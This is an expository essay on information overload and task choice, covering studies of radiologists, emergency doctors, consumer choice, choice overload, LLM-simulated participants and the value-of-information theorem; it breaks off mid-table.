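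These departures slowed radiologists down, especially when they chose the shortest scan. They worked faster when similar scans happened to come up together but slower when they sought out similar scans themselves. Ibanez and colleagues concluded that choosing a case took more time than the better order saved. Experienced radiologists departed from the queue more often but lost less time by doing so. Pearson, in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, puts the increase in reading time at 13%, or 2,494 hours a year.

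For a scan that takes three minutes, 13% is about 23 seconds, a plausible time for looking down a list and picking a case. But the study does not show that taking the shortest scans first was a bad rule. The rule is meant to shorten patients' average wait, which can fall even if each scan takes longer to read. Software that sorted the queue automatically could shorten the wait without using the radiologists' time.

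Radiologists may also value cases differently than patients do. *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* (Radiology Business) reports that low-priority scans that paid well for the work involved came back significantly sooner, apparently because radiologists picked them up sooner. The radiologists acted as if they ranked scans by value per minute, the best rule under permanent overload, but with their own pay as the measure of value.

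In a hospital emergency department, doctors choose from a shared list of waiting patients. In *Task Selection and Workload*, a working paper published as an article in 2020, KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) studied two years of records from one American hospital, covering over 90,000 visits. Doctors had 4.3 patients at a time on average, and each additional patient raised their odds of picking an easy case next by 18%. If a doctor with four patients picked an easy case 18% of the time, a doctor with eight would do so about 30% of the time.

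Easy patients spent 59% less time in the doctor's care than the others. If they also took 59% less of the doctor's working time, the $c\mu$ rule would put them first unless an hour's delay did at least 2.4 times as much harm to a sicker patient. An hour's delay does far more than 2.4 times as much harm to a patient with a possible heart attack as to one with a sprained ankle.

After adjustment for case difficulty, doctors who turned most to easy cases when busy took 5.6% longer per patient overall, or about 11 minutes on an average stay of 3.2 hours. KC and colleagues suggest that these doctors learned less because they avoided hard cases. However, their study compared different doctors over the same two years and did not follow anyone's learning, so it is equally possible that slower doctors prefer easy patients.

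The paper also reports a laboratory study in which people under a heavier load chose an easier task more often. This study deserves little weight because Francesca Gino collected and analysed its data, and Harvard later concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Her three co-authors also said on Many Co-Authors, a website that traces the data behind Gino's papers, that they had never had the raw data from this study. Gino had no part in collecting or analysing the hospital data.

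An experiment in *What's in a Queue* (Kagan, 2026) offers better evidence about cause and effect. Kagan paid online workers to fill grocery orders of one, three or ten items, which arrived while they worked. Everyone had to finish the same 42 orders. Workers who could choose which order to fill next were more than twice as likely to jump to an easy one just after a new order arrived than at other times, and they worked about 20% faster then.

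Easy orders that workers took out of turn contained more mistakes. But when Kagan compared workers only with themselves, jumping to easy orders no longer went with more errors. The link arose because careless workers liked to start with easy orders. People who enjoyed taking risks also liked to start with them.

Other workers had to follow a fixed sequence, with about a hundred people in each group. Those who took the easiest task first made about 30% fewer errors than both those who worked first come, first served and those who chose for themselves. Weaker workers got most of the benefit. Fixed sequences, particularly first come, first served, slowed down the most able workers. The experiment therefore supports the view that slow or careless workers choose easy tasks, rather than the view that easy tasks make workers slow or careless. But it lasted about half an hour, so it cannot rule out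 that doctors who avoid hard cases for years learn less.

Hiding the waiting orders from workers changed neither their speed nor their accuracy over the whole session. Slower work in quiet periods seems to have offset the burst of speed after each new arrival.

### Deadlines that should not matter

*The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments on whether people favour tasks with short deadlines even when the deadlines are irrelevant. People often have good reasons to do an urgent task first. It may be easier, bring a quicker or more certain reward, or leave time for the important task afterwards. The researchers designed the experiments to exclude these explanations.

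In one experiment, students chose between two equally demanding tasks, one paying three chocolates and the other five. When both had the same deadline, about 13% took the worse-paid task. When the worse-paid task expired in ten minutes and the other in a day, about 31% took it, although they had ample time to do either. Zhu told Medical Xpress (2018) that people were acting on "an illusion of expiration". The effect was stronger among people who thought of themselves as generally busy.

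The best rule for a choice like this is to ignore both deadlines and take the higher pay, as more than two-thirds of the students did.

### Why do some e-mails wait so long?

People answer most e-mails quickly and leave a few for weeks. In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, the physicist Albert-László Barabási (2005) explained this pattern by people handling messages in order of priority. In his data, the share of replies that took a time $\tau$ fell roughly in proportion to $1/\tau$. Under such a power law, as many replies take between 10 and 100 minutes as between 1 and 10. Message length had no clear relation to reply time.

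In his model, a person has a list of 100 tasks, each with a random priority between 0 and 1. At each step the person almost always does the task with the highest priority, and a new task with a random priority takes its place. The list soon fills with low-priority leftovers, so nearly every new task outranks them and gets done at once. If the best leftover has a priority of 0.01, it must wait until a new task ranks even lower, which happens once in 100 steps on average. Simulations of the model produced the same $1/\tau$ pattern as the e-mails.

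Daniel Stouffer, Dean Malmgren and Luís Amaral disputed both the data and the model in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005). They pointed out that the user Barabási had singled out seemed to reply most often within five seconds. They also noted that in the model 99.9% of tasks are done almost as soon as they arrive, which is unrealistic for an inbox. Barabási, Goh and Vazquez answered in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails"* that the model describes the wait from when a reader first sees a message, not from when it arrives.

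The critics then analysed the e-mail data more fully in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* (2006). They rejected the power law and found that a mixture of two log-normal distributions fitted the waiting times. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Extremely long waits are rarer under a log-normal distribution than under a power law.

In 2008, Malmgren and colleagues proposed a rival explanation for the gaps between the e-mails a person sends, one that doesn't involve priorities. In their model, people start writing at random moments, more often at some hours of the day and on some days of the week, and then send several messages in quick succession. The long gaps are mostly nights, weekends and time spent on other things.

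The shape of the distribution alone therefore cannot show that people rank their messages. Researchers would need to know how important each message was to its reader and whether the more important ones got faster replies.

### Which information survives?

People select which information to pass on, and the effects of these selections accumulate. In *The Dark Side of Information Proliferation*, Thomas Hills (2018) argues that people favour four kinds of information: what fits their beliefs, what is negative, what comes from other people, and what seems to predict something. The more information there is to attend to, the more these preferences determine what gets passed on.

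People who read balanced material on subjects such as capital punishment or climate change often end up further apart in their views than before, which suggests that they favor information that fits their beliefs. As evidence that people also favor negative information, Hills cites a 2015 experiment in which the first person in each chain read balanced articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and told the next person about it, who told the next. The benefits of triclosan soon dropped out of the accounts, while the risks remained and people added new, unsupported ones.

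In a 2006 experiment on the influence of other people, participants listened to songs and downloaded the ones they liked. Some could see how often others had downloaded each song. Popularity was more unequal in the groups that could see these counts, and different groups ended up with different hits. Copying others saves a listener time, but here it made download counts a poorer guide to which songs people would have chosen on their own.

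The preference for predictive information can mislead even someone with no other bias, because a large set of options contains more lucky results. Suppose that half of $m$ options are safe and pay a fixed amount. The other half are risky, and each pays more than the safe ones with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Someone who tries every option once and picks the best result chooses a risky one with probability

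$$1 - (1-p)^{m/2}.$$

If $p$ is 0.1, this is 10% with two options and 65% with twenty, although the quality of each risky option hasn't changed. The person's only processing error is treating one lucky result as a reliable sign.

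## Do people decide worse when they are given more information?

People sometimes decide worse when they have more information, but less often than much of the writing on overload suggests. The usual claim is that decision quality follows an inverted U, improving with information up to a point and then getting worse. Researchers have argued about this since the 1970s, largely because they could not agree on what counted as a good decision.

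### Where the inverted U came from

Schroder, Driver and Streufert set out the theory in their 1967 book *Human Information Processing*. They drew on experiments in which small teams directed a simulated military campaign while receiving messages at different rates. The teams were best at fitting their decisions into one strategy when they received around ten messages per half-hour. The three thought that people who readily combine several points of view would reach a higher peak than others, but that everyone's performance would eventually decline as information increased.

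The messages kept coming whether or not a team had dealt with the earlier ones, so they could exceed its processing capacity. But the researchers measured how closely the decisions were connected, so a team with one simple, correct plan might have scored badly.

### Choosing a detergent

Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn brought the idea into marketing in 1974, when American regulators wanted companies to tell consumers more about their products. Participants chose among 4, 8 or 12 brands of laundry detergent and received 2, 4 or 6 facts about each one, for a total of 8 to 72 facts. Because no brand was best for everybody, participants described their ideal detergent, and the researchers counted a choice as correct if it was the brand closest to that ideal. They concluded that people with a lot of information chose worse, although they felt more satisfied and more certain.

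Jacoby et al. (1974) reported a second experiment the same year in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*. It had 192 housewives consider rice and prepared dinners, with up to 16 brands and 16 facts about each. The results "tend to confirm" that there is a limit to how much information consumers can use.

J. Edward Russo, John Summers and William Wilkie soon published critical replies. One of their objections was that guessing succeeds less often when there are more brands. Someone who picks at random is right 25% of the time with four brands and 8% with twelve. Two conditions in the detergent experiment had 24 facts in total, but a random pick was three times as likely to be right in the one with four brands and six facts about each as in the one with twelve brands and two facts about each.

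To see how much this matters, suppose that a third of the participants can identify their best brand however many there are, and that the rest guess. The share who choose correctly from $n$ brands is then

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{n}.$$

| Brands | Correct by pure guessing | Correct if a third know and the rest guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 12 | 8% | 39% |

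The scores fall from 50% to 39% although nobody's ability has changed. Running the calculation backwards corrects for guessing. If a share $s$ of the participants choose correctly, the share who know their best brand is

$$k = \frac{s - 1/n}{1 - 1/n},$$

which gives a third for each row of the table. Because the total number of facts rises with the number of brands, anyone who plots uncorrected scores against total information will see a decline that has nothing to do with overload.

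The scoring also gave no credit for near misses. Suppose that a detergent brand can be worth anything from 0 to 100 to a shopper, with every value equally likely. The best of four brands is then worth 80 on average, and the second best of twelve is worth about 85. A shopper who picked the second best of twelve was still scored as wrong, while one who picked the best of four was scored as right.

In his reply, "More Information Is Better", Russo argued that the number of brands and the number of facts per brand should be analysed separately, and that people chose better when they had more facts about the same brands. In 1982, Naresh Malhotra, Arun Jain and Stephen Lagakos reanalysed the data from the early experiments with a statistical model suited to right-or-wrong answers and found no convincing sign of overload.

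### Larger loads

The critics had shown that the early data did not prove overload, but perhaps Jacoby and his colleagues had not given people enough information to overload them. In another 1982 paper, Malhotra asked people to choose among up to 25 hypothetical houses, with up to 25 facts about each. People chose worse when they had ten or more houses, or fifteen or more facts about each.

Guessing could again account for part of the decline with more houses, since a random choice is right 20% of the time with five houses and 4% with 25. It can't account for a decline with more facts, because the number of houses stays the same. But scores can also fall for another reason if the researcher works out the best house from whatever facts the participant received. A buyer who considers only the five most important facts will always pick the best house when given just those five. Given 25 facts,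 the buyer will pick the same house, but it may no longer be the best one because the other twenty facts now count too, so the buyer's score can fall even though the choice is no worse.

Sanjurjo (2009) reviewed this dispute in *Essays in decision making under cognitive load* and added another objection. Malhotra measured errors by adding up how far the chosen option was from the participant's ideal on each attribute, which makes sense only if the attributes are independent. Floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms tend to rise together, for example, so a sum over all three counts a house's size three times.

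David Grether and Louis Wilde doubted that irrelevant information does much harm. Participants in the experiments they described in *Consumer Choice and Information* (1984) were good at screening it out. The quality of participants' choices depended more on how many attributes mattered to the choice than on how many they had information about. Grether and Wilde found weak evidence of overload only when many attributes mattered and people had information on all of them.

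Kevin Lane Keller and Richard Staelin tried to settle the question in 1987 by separating the quantity of information from its quality, which they defined as the average importance of the facts to the person deciding. Decisions improved when quality rose and quantity stayed the same, but got worse when quantity rose and quality stayed the same. Keller and Staelin concluded that consumers cannot protect themselves from too much readily available information.

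In *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models* (1989), a comment on Keller and Staelin's paper, Eric Johnson and his co-author argued that the study's methods could have produced a similar pattern even if consumers had an unlimited ability to process information. If so, we cannot tell from the data whether the pattern reflects a limit in people or the way the researchers measured and analysed the choices. Keller and Staelin defended their conclusions in the same journal.

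By then Jacoby had narrowed his claim. *Perspectives on Information Overload* (Jacoby, 1984) argues that consumers can be overloaded but generally won't be, because they are selective and stop well before they reach their limit. This distinction explains much of the disagreement. Experiments that make people consider every fact test whether they can be overloaded. To test whether they will be, an experimenter has to let them choose what to look up, and shoppers in such experiments usually look at a small fraction of the facts. A doctor reading alerts is in a different position, because stopping early may mean missing something important.

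### Does the structure of information matter more than its amount?

Counting facts is a crude way to measure information. In *Decision Making in Information-Rich Environments*, Lurie (2004) reported two experiments in which entropy predicted overload better than the number of alternatives and attributes did.

A table of eight calculators with five attributes each contains forty facts, however the values are spread. If seven of the eight calculators have the same value on an attribute and one differs, each fact about that attribute carries 0.54 bits. If the eight divide evenly among four values, each fact carries 2 bits. The whole table holds about 22 bits if every attribute follows the first pattern and 80 bits if every attribute follows the second. A shopper can take in the first kind of table quickly by noting the few exceptions, but has to compare the calculators one by one in the second.

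Lurie also simulated shoppers who followed various decision rules, and found that the structure of the information affected overload by changing how much processing it required. This finding fits better with the evidence on workload than with the idea of a fixed limit in bits. It also suggests that experiments with the same number of brands and facts could reach different results because their tables differed in structure.

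### An experiment with a right answer

Researchers can avoid the problem of ideal detergents by setting a task with a correct answer. Sanjurjo and Peter Katuscak asked 176 students at the University of California, San Diego, to estimate the price of a share that would be worth either $100 or nothing in a year, with equal odds at the start. Students then saw three, six or nine signals, each either "strong" or "weak", and had 50 seconds to name a price. Signals about the company were right 65% of the time, those about the economy 60% and those about the industry 55%. The closer students came to the correct price, the more course credit they earned.

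Probability theory gives the correct price. If one signal of each type appears and all are strong, the odds that the company will do well are

$$\frac{0.65}{0.35} \times \frac{0.60}{0.40} \times \frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 3.4,$$

or 3.4 to 1, so the share is worth about $77.

The students' average error rose from $10.6 with three signals to $15.0 with nine. Sanjurjo and Katuscak took this as a weak form of overload. But more signals usually push the correct price further from $50, and nine strong signals, for example, put it at about $97. Someone who ignored the signals and always answered $50 would therefore also make larger errors with more signals. The average size of those errors, across all the signals that might appear, can be calculated from how reliable the signals are.

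| Signals | Students' average error | Average error from always answering $50 | Students' error as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10.6 | $15.0 | 71% |
| 6 | $12.6 | $20.6 | 61% |
| 9 | $15.0 | $24.7 | 61% |

Measured this way, the students made better use of six signals than of three, and did about as well with nine as with six. Their errors grew because there was more to know, and they kept learning about the same proportion of it. (The signals they actually saw may have differed somewhat from the average.)

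In a stricter form of overload, estimates would respond less strongly to the signals as more were added. Sanjurjo and Katuscak measured this response at 1.16 with three signals, 1.46 with six and 1.54 with nine. The increase from six to nine was too small to distinguish from chance, so the response levelled off but did not fall. They regretted not testing twelve or more signals.

As the load increased, students also shifted their attention toward the company signals, whose share of the total weight rose from 40% with six signals to 48% with nine. Sanjurjo suggests that sellers could exploit this. For example, a carmaker whose cars hold their value unusually well could overwhelm buyers with facts so that they give too much weight to resale value. Both the levelling off and the shift in weight appear only if the analysis leaves out the most extreme 4% of estimates. With those included, students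 kept using more information as the number of signals rose.

### More confident but no more accurate

Extra information can also do harm by making people overconfident. Collins, in *Additional information*, describes a study of handicappers, who estimate horses' chances for a living. They predicted the winners of ten-horse races, starting with five facts about each horse and receiving more in stages.

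| Facts about each horse | Winners predicted correctly | Winners they expected to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | over 30% |

The handicappers' forecasts got no worse with more information, but bets based on them could. Suppose a bet returns five dollars for every dollar staked if the chosen horse wins. A handicapper with five facts, who expects to be right 19% of the time, expects 95 cents back per dollar and declines. One with forty facts, who expects to be right 30% of the time, expects $1.50 back and bets. At the true rate of 17%, the bet returns 85 cents on average, a loss of 15 cents per dollar.

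In 1994, Fred Davis and colleagues found a stronger effect among people forecasting companies' earnings. Redundant information made the forecasters more confident and non-redundant information made them more confident still, but both made their forecasts considerably less accurate. The Jacoby experiments are a doubtful example of the same pattern, because people felt better about their choices but those choices may not have got worse. Confidence matters wherever people decide how much to risk or when to stop looking for information.

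### Is it harmful to have too many options?

Most of the evidence for choice overload, the harm from having too many options, concerns whether people choose at all and how they feel about the choice. The number of options is also separate from the amount of information about each one. A shopper may face twenty-four jams with nothing to read about any of them, or two mortgages with a hundred pages each.

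Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known study of choice overload in 2000. Collins, in *Not the jam study again*, describes how they set up a tasting table in a grocery store on two Saturdays, with either 6 or 24 jams. Anyone who came to the table got a coupon for a dollar off. Of the people who passed the small display, 40% stopped, compared with 60% at the large one. Almost 30% of those who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one.

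About twelve of every hundred people who walked past the small display bought jam, compared with about two of every hundred who walked past the large one. The large display may have drawn more people who had no intention of buying, but that can't explain the whole result, because these figures count everyone who walked past. But the difference rests on a few dozen purchases in one store, and it doesn't show whether the buyers chose well.

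Benjamin Scheibehenne and Peter Todd tried to repeat the jam study, and a similar one with chocolates, and found no such effect. With Rainer Greifeneder, they then combined the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. In their 2010 paper, the average effect of having more options was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. But the results varied between experiments more than chance would explain. In some, larger sets put people off, and in others they made people more likely to choose or happier with their choice.

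Some critics wanted to leave out experiments designed to make the effect disappear. Scheibehenne and his colleagues answered that selecting studies by their authors' intentions invites cherry-picking, and that several researchers who had tried to find choice overload had failed. They were right to keep these studies in. However, the average effect would also be near zero if a large assortment harmed people in some circumstances and helped them in others.

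Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked for such circumstances in 2015, using 99 results from published experiments. They identified four conditions that make choice overload more likely:

- The options are hard to compare, for example because each is better in a different respect and none is clearly best.
- The task is difficult, perhaps because time is short or people have to justify their choice.
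- People don't know in advance what they want.
- People intend to choose something, and are not just browsing.

Once Chernev and his colleagues took these conditions into account, they found that having more options was reliably harmful. The conditions are plausible, and they explain why a long shelf doesn't harm a regular customer who always buys the same jam. But the analysis relied on published experiments, and journals are less likely to publish experiments in which no effect was found. It also counted lower satisfaction, more regret, putting off the choice and switching to something else as harm. Putting off a choice is not necessarily a mistake. A shopper who sees 24 unfamiliar jams may sensibly decide that finding a good one would take too long, or may leave to find out more.

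The lessons for higher-stakes decisions, such as choosing among investment funds, are a separate matter, as is the theoretical question of whether information could ever harm someone who reasons perfectly and can ignore it.

### Recent experiments with people

Newer studies usually measure effort or satisfaction as well as accuracy. In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues, 2024), 240 students each saw pictures of 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 ceramic mugs, with 40 students for each number. The students rated every mug they saw and imagined buying one. Reported satisfaction rose and then fell as the number of mugs increased.

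The researchers explain this by how clearly people prefer some options to others. They turn the ratings into the probability of choosing each mug and calculate

$$I = \log_2 N - H,$$

where $N$ is the number of mugs and $H$ is the entropy of the choice. A student who likes all the mugs equally scores zero. One who is certain of a single favourite scores 3 bits with eight mugs and 4.6 bits with 24. Adding mugs therefore raises the score as long as preferences stay sharp, and lowers it once they blur.

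The theory does not explain where the peak comes from, however, because it assumes that people can evaluate only a certain number of options and are indifferent among the rest. The groups also differed in age as well as in the number of mugs. Students aged 18 to 23 made up 73% of the group with four mugs and 23% of the group with 24 mugs. The researchers measured satisfaction by how much students agreed that they would have picked their top-ranked mug in a real purchase, which is closer to a measure of certainty.

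In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) studied 134 industrial decision makers. Each used either a dashboard of charts or a chatbot to answer three questions about a factory, and each question required more information than the last. The chatbot made the work feel easier and sped up the simpler tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool consistently led to more accurate answers. Because the experiment increased the amount of information people needed, it tested the effect of harder tasks more than the effect of surplus information.

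Summaries may help people who have to decide when to stop looking. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 54 participants, who uncovered facts about two options one at a time and chose between them whenever they were ready. Some could ask an AI assistant to summarise their notes, either in outline or in detail. Those with the assistant chose more accurately and felt more confident, especially when it was hard to predict whether the next fact would be useful. Detailed summaries led people to explore more, and outlines seemed to keep them from searching too long. Quan and Chin varied how predictable the information was, not how much there was, so they did not test whether decisions improve and then worsen as information increases.

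### Simulated people

Some researchers now replace participants with software agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, built simulated shoppers whose decisions follow an inverted U as information increases. But the researchers put the decline there themselves. Their program estimates how overloaded a shopper is, using the figures that Chernev and his colleagues calculated in 2015, and converts the estimated effect $d$ into a probability of buying:

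$$P = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4} - \frac{d}{2}\right).$$

With no overload, the probability is 50%, and an effect of half a standard deviation lowers it to 26%. Without this component, simulated shoppers accepted recommendations just as often, or more often, when they had too many options. The agents are therefore useful for their intended purpose of testing sales software against customers who hesitate, but they provide no further evidence that people hesitate.

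Dai and Liu (2026), in *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload*, simulated 90 Chinese students listing the university programmes they wanted to apply to, without programming their decisions to get worse with more information. Reading twenty real online items about applications did not improve the simulated students' lists, but they reported more anxiety. Personal advice about which programmes were within reach raised the share who won a place from 90% to 99%. Only about a tenth of the online material was both relevant to a simulated student and used by that student, which may explain why it did not help.

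Language models learn from text that includes decades of articles and complaints about information overload. When an agent reports that a long feed made it anxious, it may be repeating what people usually write in that situation. It also doesn't have a human working memory limit of four chunks, so its limits may not resemble a person's. Dai and Liu use the agents to explore possible mechanisms, not as substitutes for people, and they note that such agents vary less than real people do. All their results come from a single run with one model.

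## Can extra information harm someone who reasons correctly?

On average, extra information cannot harm someone who reasons correctly, provided that it takes no time or effort to process or to ignore. The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of this in 1967. Both conditions rarely hold for overloaded people, so extra information can harm them even when they reason correctly.

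### The value-of-information theorem

In this theorem, people reason correctly if they hold consistent probabilities, revise them by Bayes' rule when they learn something, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has an infection. Treatment has a utility of 10 if the patient is infected and −5 if not, and waiting has a utility of 0 either way. The expected utility of treatment is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 5 = -2$, so the doctor should wait.

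Suppose there is a free test that is right 90% of the time. It comes back positive for 26% of such patients, and 18 of every 26 who test positive are infected. Treating only those who test positive is worth $0.18 \times 10 - 0.08 \times 5 = 1.4$ for each patient tested, so the test raises the doctor's expected utility from 0 to 1.4. If the test were right only 60% of the time, treating those who test positive would be worth $0.12 \times 10 - 0.32 \times 5 = -0.4$, and the doctor should wait whatever the result. The test would then be useless, but a doctor who ignored it would not be harmed, because her expected utility would still be 0.

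For the general proof, let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, $p(e \mid s)$ the probability of seeing evidence $e$ in that state, and $u(a,s)$ the utility of action $a$. Someone who sees the evidence before choosing can expect

$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,p(e \mid s)\,u(a,s).$$

Someone who chooses without it must take the same action whatever the evidence would have been, and can expect

$$\max_a \sum_e \sum_s p(s)\,p(e \mid s)\,u(a,s).$$

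Picking the best action for each $e$ is at least as good as picking one action for all of them, so the first amount is never smaller than the second. The two are equal only if a single action is best for every $e$.

Others reached this result before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved the result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published in 1990, sixty years after his death.

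In 1951 and 1953 the American statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result about any two sources of information. One source is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other by leaving out details or adding random errors. The summary line of a test report, for example, is a garbling of the report. Blackwell showed that people who reason correctly always do at least as well with the original as with the garbling, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever decision they face. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first.

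Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked in this way. For example, a doctor who mainly fears leaving infections untreated is better off with a test that never misses an infection but raises many false alarms, while a test that misses some infections but never raises a false alarm suits a doctor who mainly fears treating healthy people.

The theorem concerns averages, so true information can still mislead someone on a particular occasion. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines a person who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors has a utility of 8, while going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average. The person plans to stay in, but learns that it isn't raining, goes out and finds that it is windy, and so ends up 2 worse off than if they had stayed in. Finding out whether it is raining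 still raises the expected utility from 8 to 9.3, because the gain on sunny days outweighs the loss on windy ones.

### Why limited capacity is not enough

A doctor who has time for 40 alerts a day is no worse off when the number arriving rises from 40 to 150, as long as recognising the useful ones takes no time or effort. An agent with a fixed capacity chooses the best set of inputs it can process. New inputs give it more sets to choose from and remove none, so the best set cannot get worse.

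Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, argued that an observation cannot make a decision worse because "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). Rational inattention, the main economic theory of limited attention, also assumes that people are free to ignore information.

Even if ignoring information takes no effort, extra information can make decisions worse when paying attention does take effort. Suppose a doctor can read a full laboratory report, which takes effort worth 4 and leads to a decision worth 10, for a net gain of 6. The laboratory then adds a summary, which takes effort worth 1 and leads to a decision worth 8 on average. The doctor should now read only the summary, for a net gain of 7. The doctor is better off, but the patient gets worse treatment on average, and an experimenter who scored only the decisions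 would conclude that the extra information had done harm.

The patient would therefore prefer that the laboratory had left out the summary. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) models this kind of conflict mathematically. A principal chooses what information to give an agent, who must make the effort to pay attention to it. The principal may do best to withhold some information even if both want the same decision.

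### The cost of sorting

Free ignoring fails when people have to read a message to find out whether they need it. Suppose that an inbox contains $n$ messages and that one of them is worth 10 to the reader. The others are worthless, they all look alike, and each costs 1 to read. The reader opens them in random order and stops after finding the useful one, which is equally likely to be in any position, so the average number read is $(n+1)/2$. The expected net value is

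$$10 - \frac{n+1}{2}.$$

| Messages | Average number read | Net value of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 8 | 2 |
| 19 | 10 | 0 |
| 25 | 13 | −3 |

With more than 19 messages, the best choice is to read none and accept a value of zero. Reading a few and then giving up is no better, because each worthless message the reader opens makes the useful one easier to find among the rest. If starting is worthwhile, continuing after a worthless message is even more worthwhile.

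The inbox contains as much useful information with 25 messages as with one, but the reader no longer benefits from it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when processing takes negligible effort. The loss can never exceed 9, because the reader can always ignore the whole inbox, even if they can't skip only the worthless messages.

Reading stops being worthwhile at a smaller number of messages if the reader can't tell when to stop. If each message independently has one chance in $n$ of being worth 10, the reader learns nothing about the rest from finding a useful one. Reading a message is then worthwhile only if $10/n$ is more than 1, so the limit is 10 messages instead of 19. Good labels raise the limit. If the sender's name identifies the useful message and checking a name lowers the payoff by 0.1, searching is worthwhile with up to 179 messages.

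Limited capacity does cause harm when the reader cannot tell which messages are useful. A doctor with time to read forty alerts will see the one that matters if only forty arrive. If 150 arrive and they all look alike, the chance of seeing it falls to 27%, even if reading takes no effort. Dai and Liu measure this dilution by the expected number of items that are both relevant and attended to, which they call *effective* information.

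Savage gave the example of someone betting on a remote digit of π. Strictly speaking, the theory requires this person to calculate the digit, even if the calculation would cost more than they could win. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that this would lead to paradox.

### Inputs that cannot be ignored

A person can leave an inbox closed, but a ringing phone interrupts them. Suppose the useful message, worth 10, comes as one of $n$ phone calls, and each call takes away 1 unit of value whether or not the person wants it. The net value is then $10 - n$. With 30 calls the person is 20 worse off than with none, whereas someone with an inbox could have read nothing and ended at zero. The doctor whose chime announced every new message was in the same position, and got less done as more messages arrived.

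Information can also be unpleasant in itself. Pettigrew discusses a climate change denier who has built his identity and friendships around his belief. Changing his mind would hurt him more than better decisions would help him, so by his own values he does best to avoid the evidence. Pettigrew replies that we can criticise those values. Either way, the information isn't free in the theorem's sense, because learning it would itself hurt him.

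Extra information can harm someone who has to act on it according to a fixed rule. Suppose a clinic's policy is to treat anyone whose chance of infection exceeds 25%, although in the earlier example treatment is worthwhile only above 33%. Without a test, the doctor waits, which is worth 0. A positive result from the test that is right 60% of the time raises the chance of infection to 27%. The doctor then has to treat, and the clinic loses an average of 0.4 per patient tested.

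*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can raise a fixed rule's expected loss if, and only if, that loss is not a concave function of the decision maker's beliefs. The beliefs that evidence could lead to average out to the current belief. If the function is concave, its average over those possible beliefs is no higher than its value at the current belief, so the evidence cannot raise the expected loss. The expected loss of the clinic's rule is not concave because it jumps at 25%.

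Extra information can mislead a person whose memory is limited. The agent in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) cannot remember every signal and keeps only a rough impression with a few possible levels. Suppose that 70% of reports about a good company are favourable, but so are 55% of reports about a bad one. Someone who counted the reports could eventually tell the two companies apart. An agent whose impression moves up or down one level with each report will tend to form a favourable view of either company, and more reports can strengthen this bias.

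Wheeler argues that even careful reasoners may want to avoid free information if their probabilities are vague. In his example, someone can say only that Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup is between 10% and 90%. A fair coin is about to land, and this person must either accept a bet or pay 50 cents to avoid it. Someone who accepts wins a euro if the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or tails and Germany doesn't, and otherwise loses a euro.

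Before the toss, the chance of winning the bet is exactly 50% whatever Germany's chances are. The bet's expected value is therefore zero, which is better than paying 50 cents. But once the person sees heads, winning the bet depends entirely on whether Germany wins, so the chance of winning could be as low as 10%, for an expected loss of 80 cents. Seeing tails has the same effect. A person who always chooses the option with the best worst case will pay the 50 cents however the coin lands, and so would rather not see the result.

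This person does not maximise expected utility, so the example doesn't refute Good's theorem. Decision theorists disagree about whether the person still reasons correctly. The harm also occurs only if the person can't stick to an earlier plan, since someone already committed to the bet could watch the coin without loss.

### Senders with their own aims

The value of a message can depend on how the sender chose it. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those colours and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before the owner speaks, the bet's expected loss is a third, so the listener should refuse it.

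A listener who takes either statement at face value will raise the chance of teal to a half, accept the bet every time and lose a third on average. A listener who knows the owner's habits will realise that "teal or ochre" always means ochre, accept only after hearing "rose or teal", and gain a third on average. Reasoning correctly includes taking account of how a message came about, and the theorem applies only to people who do this.

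Information can harm even a perfect reasoner if other people react to it. Wheeler takes an example from a textbook by the economist Martin Osborne. Carol chooses T or B while Dan chooses L, M or R. There are two equally likely states. The table shows one version of the payoffs in the first state, with Carol's listed first.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
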